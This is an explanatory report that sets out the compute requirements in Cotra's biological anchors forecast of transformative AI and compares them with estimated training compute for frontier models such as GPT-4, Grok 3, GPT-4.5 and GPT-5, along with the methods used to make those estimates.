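# Frontier training compute from 2023 to 2025 compared with the requirements in the biological anchors report

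## What compute did the biological anchors report say would be needed?

The biological anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), forecasts when artificial intelligence might become powerful enough to change the world economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on risks from AI. The forecast depends on how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system. Nobody knew that number, so Cotra estimated the computation in natural processes that had already produced intelligence, such as a human childhood or the evolution of nervous systems, and used the results as anchors for a guess about machines. This produced six hypotheses, with central values from about 1e28 to about 1e41 operations.

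The report, a four-part draft of more than 200 pages, was never finalized but became a standard reference. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, recommends it, with caveats, as the most informative forecast of its kind. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites a 2023 survey of what people rely on for their views about AI timing, in which the report ranked second only to respondents' own "inside view". Developers have since trained models far larger than any that existed in 2020, so Cotra's estimates can now be compared with real training runs.

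### What the numbers count

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of fractional numbers. The notation 1e25 means 10 to the power 25, and an order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. In a training run, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the many numerical settings inside it, until the model performs well on a body of data. Training compute here means only the FLOP used in the final run. It includes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training on tasks and feedback, but excludes experiments and failed attempts. The most compute-intensive run of 2019 trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra estimated that it used about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million.

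Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra quantified this in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), as growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This definition doesn't specify what the software looks like. To have something whose compute requirements she could estimate, Cotra used a proxy, the "transformative model", a single trained model that would bring about this acceleration if many copies of it worked across the economy. A virtual human who could do any remote job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person would qualify, though something a little less capable might too.

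The proxy could give too late a date if several specialized models together transform the economy before any single model could. It could give too early a date if a shortage of data and training environments delays a run that a developer can already afford.

Each hypothesis gives a probability distribution for the 2020 requirement, the training compute that would be enough for a transformative model with the methods of 2020. This assumes that researchers have the architectures and algorithms of that year, roughly two to five years of effort to make them work, and whatever data and environments the training run needs. The model also has to transform the world of 2020. In Cotra's example, a model from that year would make the economy double by about 2024. The requirement is lower for later years because algorithms improve.

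### The neural network formula

Three of the six hypotheses share a single derivation, and together they carry 65% of the probability. Cotra supposes that a transformative model would be a neural network of the ordinary kind, scaled up until it runs on about as much computation as a human brain, and then works out what it would cost to train. The formula is:

**Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)**

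F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, so F × H is the computation needed to process one data point. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants, so K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train the model.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, repeats Cotra's example in an explainer on the report. People read three or four words per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. If a model performs a thousand times as many FLOP per clock second as a brain but also reads a thousand times faster than a person, it performs the same number of FLOP per subjective second as the brain.

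The value of F starts from an estimate by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith of the compute needed to run the brain's "software" on a computer. As Cotra summarized the argument to Filan, each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP. Computation inside the neurons does not dominate the total, since there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. The total comes to about 1e15 FLOP per second. Critics suspect that the brain does more computation than this count includes. Cotra called the figure the most important parameter in the exercise because every hypothesis uses it.

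Cotra then adjusted her brain estimate to get the compute needed to run a transformative model. Such a model need not do everything a brain does, which might lower the requirement by one order of magnitude. But human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, so she added a couple of orders of magnitude. Cameras, for instance, still lag behind eyes on size and manufacturing cost. Her resulting median was 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain.

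Cotra estimated the parameter count from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and a model working at human speed would process one between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Dividing 1e16 by the product of those ranges gives 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. The median is 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

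The remaining input is the number of data points. The exponent α has a median of 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many data points. One of Cotra's worked examples uses 1,700 for K. With these central values, the formula gives 6.5e14 data points, and therefore about 6e30 FLOP per subjective second of horizon. Her reported medians imply a figure closer to 1e30. The two figures need not agree exactly because she combined full probability distributions rather than single values, and a gap of less than one OOM is small compared with the other uncertainties.

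### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is how much experience, in subjective time, it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It determines how much compute each data point requires. Cotra gave Filan several examples. A language model predicts the next word and is scored immediately. A StarCraft program plays for ten minutes before the game is won or lost. A student works on a hard mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer. An animal lives for some years and either reproduces or does not. Each of these is one data point, and the animal's requires tens of millions of times as much compute as the language model's.

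Horizon length describes the training problem, not how long a finished model can work on a task by itself. It is also different from noise in the feedback. If a teacher graded only one answer in ten, a model would need more examples, but a developer could run them in parallel. With a long horizon, the steps have to happen one after another before any feedback arrives.

Most real problems mix short and long horizons, which is why the report calls the horizon "effective". In one of Cotra's illustrations, a simulated body has to learn how to move, a complicated skill with immediate feedback, and that it should go left, a simple fact with feedback only after 10,000 steps. If learning to move takes 1,000 times as many data points as learning the direction, the average horizon is about 11 steps. Something similar seems to have happened with OpenAI's system for the video game Dota. A match lasts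 about 20 minutes, but the system trained with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent reflexes made up for mediocre strategy.

The case for a long horizon in transformative AI rests on how quickly people learn. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of data, needs far more experience than a person does. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, and GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. A model that took over a wide range of jobs, or did the hardest parts of science, would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand. She expected that they would have to train a model to become a good learner, which researchers call meta-learning. Animals became good learners through natural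 selection, which provided feedback about once per generation. Read naively, that precedent implies a horizon of months or years.

But Cotra also described several possible shortcuts. A model can imitate human experts, or people can reward steps that they expect to help later. A model can learn short pieces of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on small problems may carry over to large ones, just as the rules of addition are the same for any number of digits. Several researchers had also told her that learning to predict what comes next might take nearly all the training compute, with other skills needing only a little extra. Cotra also thought that models with short horizons could do, or greatly speed up, a good deal of ordinary work, such as customer service, routine programming and the tasks of a personal assistant. She guessed that more than 5% of economically valuable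 labor was within their reach, which is still far short of transformative.

The balance between the two sides depends on facts that nobody had in 2020. In one toy calculation, the report assigns a fraction q of the training data to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to a horizon of 32 years. The effective horizon of the whole is 15 subjective minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 subjective years if q is 0.2.

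As an example, Cotra applied the formula to a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one subjective hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Her answer was about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 price. (Her written multiplication uses 1e11 instead of the parameter count, which would give 4e26 FLOP, so her answer evidently uses 3e9.) She thought the $200 million cost explained why nobody had demonstrated such a model yet.

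### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra could not settle on one horizon length, so she divided the plausible values into three ranges and treated each range as a separate hypothesis. She assumed that every order of magnitude within a range was equally likely.

- The short range runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), with a median of 32 seconds. The median requirement is about 1e31 FLOP.
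- The medium range runs from 1,000 to 1 million subjective seconds (about 1.7 weeks), with a median of 8.8 hours. The median requirement is about 3e34 FLOP.
- The long range runs up to 1 billion subjective seconds (about 32 years), with a median of about one year. The median requirement is about 1e38 FLOP.

Cotra's text mistakenly gives the lower edge of the long range as 8.8 hours, which is the median of the medium range. The lower edge should be 1 million seconds (1.7 weeks), because she writes that all three ranges span three orders of magnitude. The median of one year also fits this value, whereas a lower edge of 8.8 hours would give a median of about two months. Epoch AI also gives the range as 1e6 to 1e9 seconds.

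Epoch AI's medians are slightly different, at 1e32 for the short range and 1e37 for the long one. Rounding probably explains most of the difference. At 1e30 FLOP per second of horizon, the three medians would be about 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37, and the first and last are halfway between two powers of ten. Epoch AI also lists somewhat different weights. The figures here come from Cotra's own text.

### The genome anchor

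The genome hypothesis uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and human researchers might manage something similar. Cotra therefore set the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5e8, but kept the model's computation at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. The horizon is long, between 1 and 32 subjective years, because the aim is to reproduce an ability that evolution selected for across generations. The median is about 3e33 FLOP, between the medians of the short and medium horizon hypotheses.

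Taken literally, the idea would require researchers to design, within a few years, a network that performs millions of operations per parameter, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. Cotra was skeptical that they could. She preferred a looser reading, in which the network is an ordinary one and the genome is only a guide to how much of its training must be long-horizon, which takes more compute.

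She also gave evidence against both readings. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. By her arithmetic, if 7.5e8 data points were enough, the model that learns new video games would have cost between $2 million and $3 million, but no such model existed despite various attempts at meta-learning.

### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime hypothesis bases its estimate of training compute on the total computation a brain performs from birth to peak productivity, rather than on model size and data. At 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, that total is 1e24 FLOP, only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar.

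Cotra moved the median up by three OOM, to 1e27, because she did not believe that machines would learn as efficiently as children. GPT-3 had already gone through about a hundred human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar through ten thousand lifetimes of play, and neither was close to transformative. Children may also start life with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a network would have to learn. An informal comparison of human technology with nature suggested that artifacts cost three to five OOM more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She called the choice of three OOM "somewhat arbitrary". A later adjustment, which assigns less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, raises the median again, to about 1e28.

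Cotra saw two ways the hypothesis could turn out to be true, and thought both were unlikely. A model that used only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second might be large enough, with a horizon of one to ten seconds, or researchers might train a very large model on vastly less data than 2020 trends implied.

### The evolution anchor

At the other end, Cotra estimated the computation in all the nervous systems that ever lived, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. That period lasted about 1e16 seconds. She took nematodes, which are tiny worms, as the typical animal. Perhaps 1e21 of them are alive at any time, each with a nervous system that performs about 10,000 FLOP per second, for a total of 1e25 FLOP per second. All living humans together perform about 7e24 FLOP per second, and for most of the past there were far fewer humans. Multiplying 1e25 FLOP per second by 1e16 seconds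 gives 1e41 FLOP.

Cotra thought researchers could do better than this in obvious ways. Natural populations are larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. She still left the median at 1e41, partly because she had spent the least time on this hypothesis and partly to make up for computation she had left out, such as that done by the forerunners of neurons.

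The evolution anchor's estimate of 1e41 FLOP has drawn particular criticism for counting only the computation done by neurons and omitting the environment they respond to. Rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating that environment too, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. Ahuja and Schmidt credit this objection to Nuño Sempere. If it holds, the estimate is too low, possibly by many orders of magnitude, which would matter most to readers who treat the evolution anchor as an upper bound.

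Cotra tentatively assumed throughout the report that running the model would take more compute than running its environment. This is clearly true for text, code, images and video. For games, she understood the two to take similar amounts of compute, and she saw no reason for the environments' compute needs to grow faster than the models'. Evolution may not require an elaborate environment either.

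Doubling the compute estimate to include a simulated environment would add only 0.3 OOM, and it would provide about 2e10 FLOP per second for every square meter of the Earth's surface. That could support a fairly detailed physical simulation. Divided among 1e21 worms, however, the added compute is only 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm's surroundings, and simulating a realistic world for every worm would raise the total by several OOM. The size of the error therefore depends on how coarse a world can be and still give rise to intelligence, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

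Ahuja and Schmidt tried to extend Sempere's criticism but made little progress, so they tried a different check, which converts the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP. An earlier version of this calculation used the theoretical minimum energy for a computation. They instead used the actual efficiency of the human brain, which gives an upper bound of 6e40 FLOP, and that of the whole human body, which gives 2e40. Both are a little below Cotra's figure. These bounds hold only if the rest of nature processes information no more efficiently than a brain or a body does, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is a safe assumption. Even then, a digital computer might not be able to simulate weather, soil and immune systems at the same rate, so the objection about environments remains. It matters little here because the evolution anchor has a low probability and requires far more compute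 than any developer could afford.

### Weights and widths

Cotra gave each hypothesis a weight, the probability that the smallest sufficient amount of compute follows that hypothesis's distribution. Starting from the top, she was 90% confident that the compute of the evolution anchor or less would be enough. Her main reason was that AlphaStar's entire run amounts to less than a second of evolutionary history, so if it had progressed only as fast as evolution, it should have been no more capable than the first tiny jellyfish-like animals. She was 80% confident that the compute of the long horizon hypothesis, which she regarded as a cautious default, or less would be enough. She gave the medium horizon hypothesis the most weight because some of the shortcuts seemed likely to work, but perhaps not well enough to shorten the horizon from months to minutes.

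| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total | Inputs that set the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 1e27, then 1e28 after adjustment | 5% | 5% | Standard deviation of about 5 OOM, skewed upward, plus uncertainty about the brain |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 1 to 1e3 seconds | 1e31 | 20% | 25% | 3 OOM of horizon, plus model size and data needs |
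| Genome | 7.5e8 parameters, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% | 35% | 3 OOM either way in parameters, 1.5 OOM of horizon, plus model computation and data needs |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 1e3 to 1e6 seconds | 3e34 | 30% | 65% | As for short horizon |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 1e6 to 1e9 seconds | 1e38 | 15% | 80% | As for short horizon |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% | 90% | Standard deviation of about 5 OOM, skewed downward, plus uncertainty about the history |
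| None of these | Requirement above the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% | 100% | Not estimated |

The weights are the most subjective part of the report, and Cotra told Filan that nearly all the criticism she had received was about them. Some readers thought the compute in the lifetime anchor would be enough, while others thought TAI would take nearly as much as evolution. When she tried weighting all the hypotheses equally as a check, the median forecast date hardly moved, but the chance of TAI within five or ten years changed a lot.

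The distributions behind the medians are very wide and overlap, so the medians are not six separate predictions. Cotra shows the distributions as charts without printed percentiles, so readers have to infer their widths from the inputs in the table. In the neural network hypotheses, the three OOM of horizon length account for only part of the spread. The model's computation enters the estimate twice, first as the computation per subjective second and again through the number of parameters, which affects how much data is needed. An error of one OOM in the model's computation therefore shifts the result by almost two. Cotra aimed for a spread of roughly five OOM on either side of the anchor.

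The adjustment for compute that was already affordable affects only values below 1e27 FLOP, and it removed about 10% of the short horizon distribution. Before the adjustment, roughly a tenth or more of the probability was therefore at least four orders of magnitude below the median of 1e31 FLOP. If the distribution was a bell curve, its standard deviation was about three orders of magnitude or more.

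The overlap between the distributions matters because Cotra would count a hypothesis as having worked out if researchers trained a transformative model with an amount of compute squarely inside its distribution, even if the training run looked nothing like the one she described. A requirement of 1e31 FLOP would be at the center of the short horizon distribution, but also in the long upper tail of the lifetime distribution and toward the low end of the medium horizon distribution.

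The distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. When Epoch AI proposed an alternative method, it objected to this breadth and to the number of free variables behind it. It added that models of this type are hard to test because they tend to produce forecasts only for human-level AI.

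## How much compute did frontier models use from 2023 to 2025?

The largest training runs grew from about 2e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 5e26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. GPT-4 used about 200 times as much compute as AlphaStar, the largest run of 2019. But many of the best models of these years used no more than two or three times GPT-4's compute.

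Nearly all of these figures are estimates by outsiders, since developers usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. Epoch AI searched developers' releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads for models trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. By about the middle of 2025, it had found 33 models that probably met this threshold and 22 more that might have.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

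The most reliable method multiplies a model's parameters by its training data. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs about two FLOP per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter, so training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

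6 × 4.05e11 parameters × 1.56e13 tokens = 3.8e25 FLOP

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts toward the estimate of training compute. The bigger limitation is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the number of parameters or training tokens for their leading models.

A second method starts from the hardware. An outsider multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and their utilization, the share of that peak they reach in practice. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1e14 FLOP per second. With a run of 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, and a utilization of one third, the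 calculation is:

25,000 chips × 8.2e6 seconds × 3.1e14 FLOP per second × 0.33 = 2.1e25 FLOP

Epoch AI also used hardware and training duration, and reached the same estimate. Utilization is usually a guess. At 25% the estimate would be 1.6e25 FLOP, and at 45% it would be 2.9e25 FLOP. Newer chips add another uncertainty because they run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so guessing the wrong format makes the estimate wrong by about a factor of two.

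If the number of chips is secret, compute can be estimated from the cost of the run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". At a rental price of $2 per hour for an H100, the chip that succeeded the A100, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 4e14 FLOP per second, so the total is about 2e25 FLOP. This estimate is rough because "a few" tens of millions is vague and rental prices vary. From a similar description of the cost of the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI could only narrow its compute to between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. Anthropic separately told a writer, whose note the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model.

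When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores, a method it calls imputation. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. In a hypothetical example, if one benchmark's curve passes through 50% at 1e25 FLOP and 73% at 1e26, a score of 65% corresponds to about 4e25 FLOP. If two other benchmarks give 2e25 and 9e25, the median is 4e25.

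Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out each model with known compute in turn and estimating its compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6e25 FLOP instead of 3.8e25. For DeepSeek-V2, a smaller Chinese model, it gave 4.6e24 instead of 1.0e24.

The method is least precise when a model scores near the maximum on a test, because the curve flattens there. In the invented example, raising a score from 50% to 52% raises the compute estimate by about 20%, while raising it from 90% to 92% raises the estimate by about 75%. The method also tends to overestimate the compute used by newer models, which get more out of each FLOP. Epoch AI tried to limit this bias by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not impute a figure for Google's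 Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it had used the method on. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their scores depend partly on inference compute.

An average error of a factor of 2.2 is about a third of an order of magnitude. This is small compared with the gaps between most of Cotra's medians, but large enough to change the ranking of models with similar compute. Imputed figures also can't be used to measure how capability depends on compute, because they were derived from capability. Epoch AI imputed its estimates for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Amodei's remark about cost gives some independent support to the Claude estimate.

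### Estimates for the main models

Epoch AI grades its estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP does not include Grok 4 or GPT-5.

| Model | Developer and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Confidence grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1 | Low-precision | Chips and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google, December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 2.4 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores and hardware |
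| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, June 2024 | 3.6e25 | 1.7 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores, with a remark on cost |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | High-precision | Parameters and data |
| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 22 | High-precision | Chips, duration and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 6.4e25, or about 2e26 | 3, or 10 | Low-precision, for the lower figure | Benchmark scores, or OpenAI's description |
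| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 1.5e26 | 7 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | About 5e26 | 24 | Not graded | Outside estimate |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Unknown | Not graded | Inference from OpenAI's situation |

This report gives two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute because the evidence conflicts. Epoch AI estimated 6.4e25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. OpenAI described the model as roughly a tenfold scale-up from GPT-4, which would put it at about 2e26 FLOP. The estimates differ by a factor of 3.3, which is more than the average error of imputing compute from benchmark scores but within that method's 90% interval.

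The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Imputation assumes that a model performs about as well for its compute as the reference models did, so it underestimates the compute of a large model with mediocre scores. GPT-4.5 was apparently such a model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

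Epoch AI's other remarks about GPT-4.5 also fit the higher figure better. In its entry for Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining and suggests in a footnote that the total cost was slightly below the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, $200 million buys about 1.4e26 FLOP and $500 million about 3.6e26.

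The same conversion gives a rough check on Grok 4. At that price, $500 million would buy somewhat less than the 5e26 FLOP usually estimated for the model. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a 1e27 FLOP run, but calls them dubious and notes other estimates closer to 1e26.

The figure for Claude Opus 4 is the least well supported in the table. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP. It reasoned that Opus 4 was a larger model, almost certainly had a larger training run, and might be on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. This gave a probable range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP, and the listed figure is near the top of that range.

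### The largest models and the best models

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it was the largest known model and the most capable. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models grew about fivefold a year, and the table is consistent with that estimate. Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used 22 times as much compute, a growth rate of almost exactly fivefold a year. Grok 4 used only slightly more compute than Grok 3, so the rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4 is closer to fourfold.

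Training compute grew far more slowly for the best models than for the largest runs. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute (less than about 6e25 FLOP). If their compute had grown as fast as that of the largest runs, a model made two and a half years after GPT-4 would have used more than 50 times as much as GPT-4.

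Data that the developers published later support this. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. It depends only on pretraining, not on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists many of the values. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, while GPT-4.5 is clearly lower, at 0.876. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279.

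The simplest explanation is that each of these series came from a single pretrained model, or from nearly identical ones, and improved through post-training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 3.8e25 FLOP, so o1 and o3 would have used about that much plus the compute for their reasoning training. Its estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also nearly equal, at 3.6e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP. The losses for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are on different scales, so they can only be compared within one company. o3 scores well above GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index, even though GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text.

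The two Grok models are the clearest examples of large training runs that did not produce a matching lead in performance. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that the other labs had invested in heavily.

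Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a less certain case. Epoch AI named it as a model that used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4 without clearly beating its best competitors. But the estimate in the list of large models is 5.2e25 FLOP, only 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. That estimate is preliminary and dates from when Meta was still training the model.

A comparison with Cotra's hypotheses therefore needs one series for the largest training runs, to show how much compute a developer had managed to put into a single model, and another for the most capable models, to show what AI could do. The most capable models often used several times less compute, so combining Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP with GPT-5's abilities would describe a system that did not exist.

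### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Another such increase from GPT-4 would have required about 2e27 FLOP, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. That would put GPT-5 below about 2e26 FLOP by one estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, or below 6.4e25 FLOP by the imputed estimate. OpenAI has confirmed neither figure, so Epoch AI's conclusion is based on what the company could do and had reason to do at the time.

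Before the autumn of 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it required far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could use these methods to cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten and keep the same performance.

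OpenAI could have made an even better model by applying the same methods to GPT-4.5 instead of a smaller model, but according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time. Reasoning training involves many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model because the model has to run through its practice tasks over and over. Someone also has to design and collect high-quality tasks and data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Under that pressure, OpenAI seems to have scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

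A smaller model is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI considers this less important because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means training a small model to imitate the large one.

The supply of chips also limited any attempt at a much larger run. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. By one estimate, 44% of the company's compute went to serving users, so a run of that size would have left very little for experiments. To keep increasing training compute a hundredfold every two years, a company would have to expand its total compute tenfold every year, which You considered unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but would still require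 almost fivefold growth a year.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon be a large part of total training compute, and post-training would no longer be a low-compute alternative to more pretraining. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

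### What the count leaves out

Experiments before a final training run can cost far more than the run itself. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025, based on projections reported by The Information, a technology news outlet. If GPT-4.5's final run cost between $200 million and $500 million, that was 4% to 10% of the 2024 total. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run took less.

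A comparison with Cotra's report should leave out experiments, because her 2020 requirement leaves them out too. Adding all of OpenAI's experiments to the compute for the real training runs, but not to her requirement, would make the runs look much closer to her medians than they were.

Compute used to make training data is harder to classify. A developer can use a large model to write text for a smaller one or to grade its answers. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, Epoch AI notes that distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, can all use significant compute that regulators' frameworks often don't count. These omissions mattered less when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90% to 99% of training compute.

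To generate a token, a model performs about two FLOP for each parameter it uses. A large model that used a trillion parameters per token to write 5 trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model would therefore perform 1e25 FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4. The smaller model's total would include neither this compute nor the compute used to train the large model. Cotra's definition is little help in deciding whether to count them, since she assumed that a developer had whatever data the run needed.

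Outsiders rarely know how much a larger model contributed to a particular model's training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, because Amodei said that its training did not involve a larger or more expensive model in any way. Its low training compute was therefore a real saving rather than a shift of compute to a larger model.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, and that many used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, and 机器之心 reported the statement. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, McCandlish confirmed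 in a follow-up that the figure includes post-training.

This was surprising because it implies that most of the Claude models of 2026 used at most a quarter of the compute that xAI had used for Grok 3 in early 2025. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributed the gap between compute and capability to fast algorithmic progress. Kaplan also wrote that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single run. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic data need so much of it.

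McCandlish had a policy argument to make. Laws in California and New York use 1e26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 1e25. IT之家 reports McCandlish saying that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A company might have reasons to play down its compute, but this disclosure is more credible than one that would have spared Anthropic regulation.

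McCandlish's statement is qualified by the word "most", so it does not set an upper limit on the largest training runs of 2026. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute on LessWrong, quoted it in a reply to backslashN and pointed out that it is consistent with more than 1e26 FLOP for Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5 too. There is some independent support for this in the case of Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that model, counts a scale-up of training compute as a likely factor in its unusually large jump in capability, although Anthropic credited the identifiable gains to human research.

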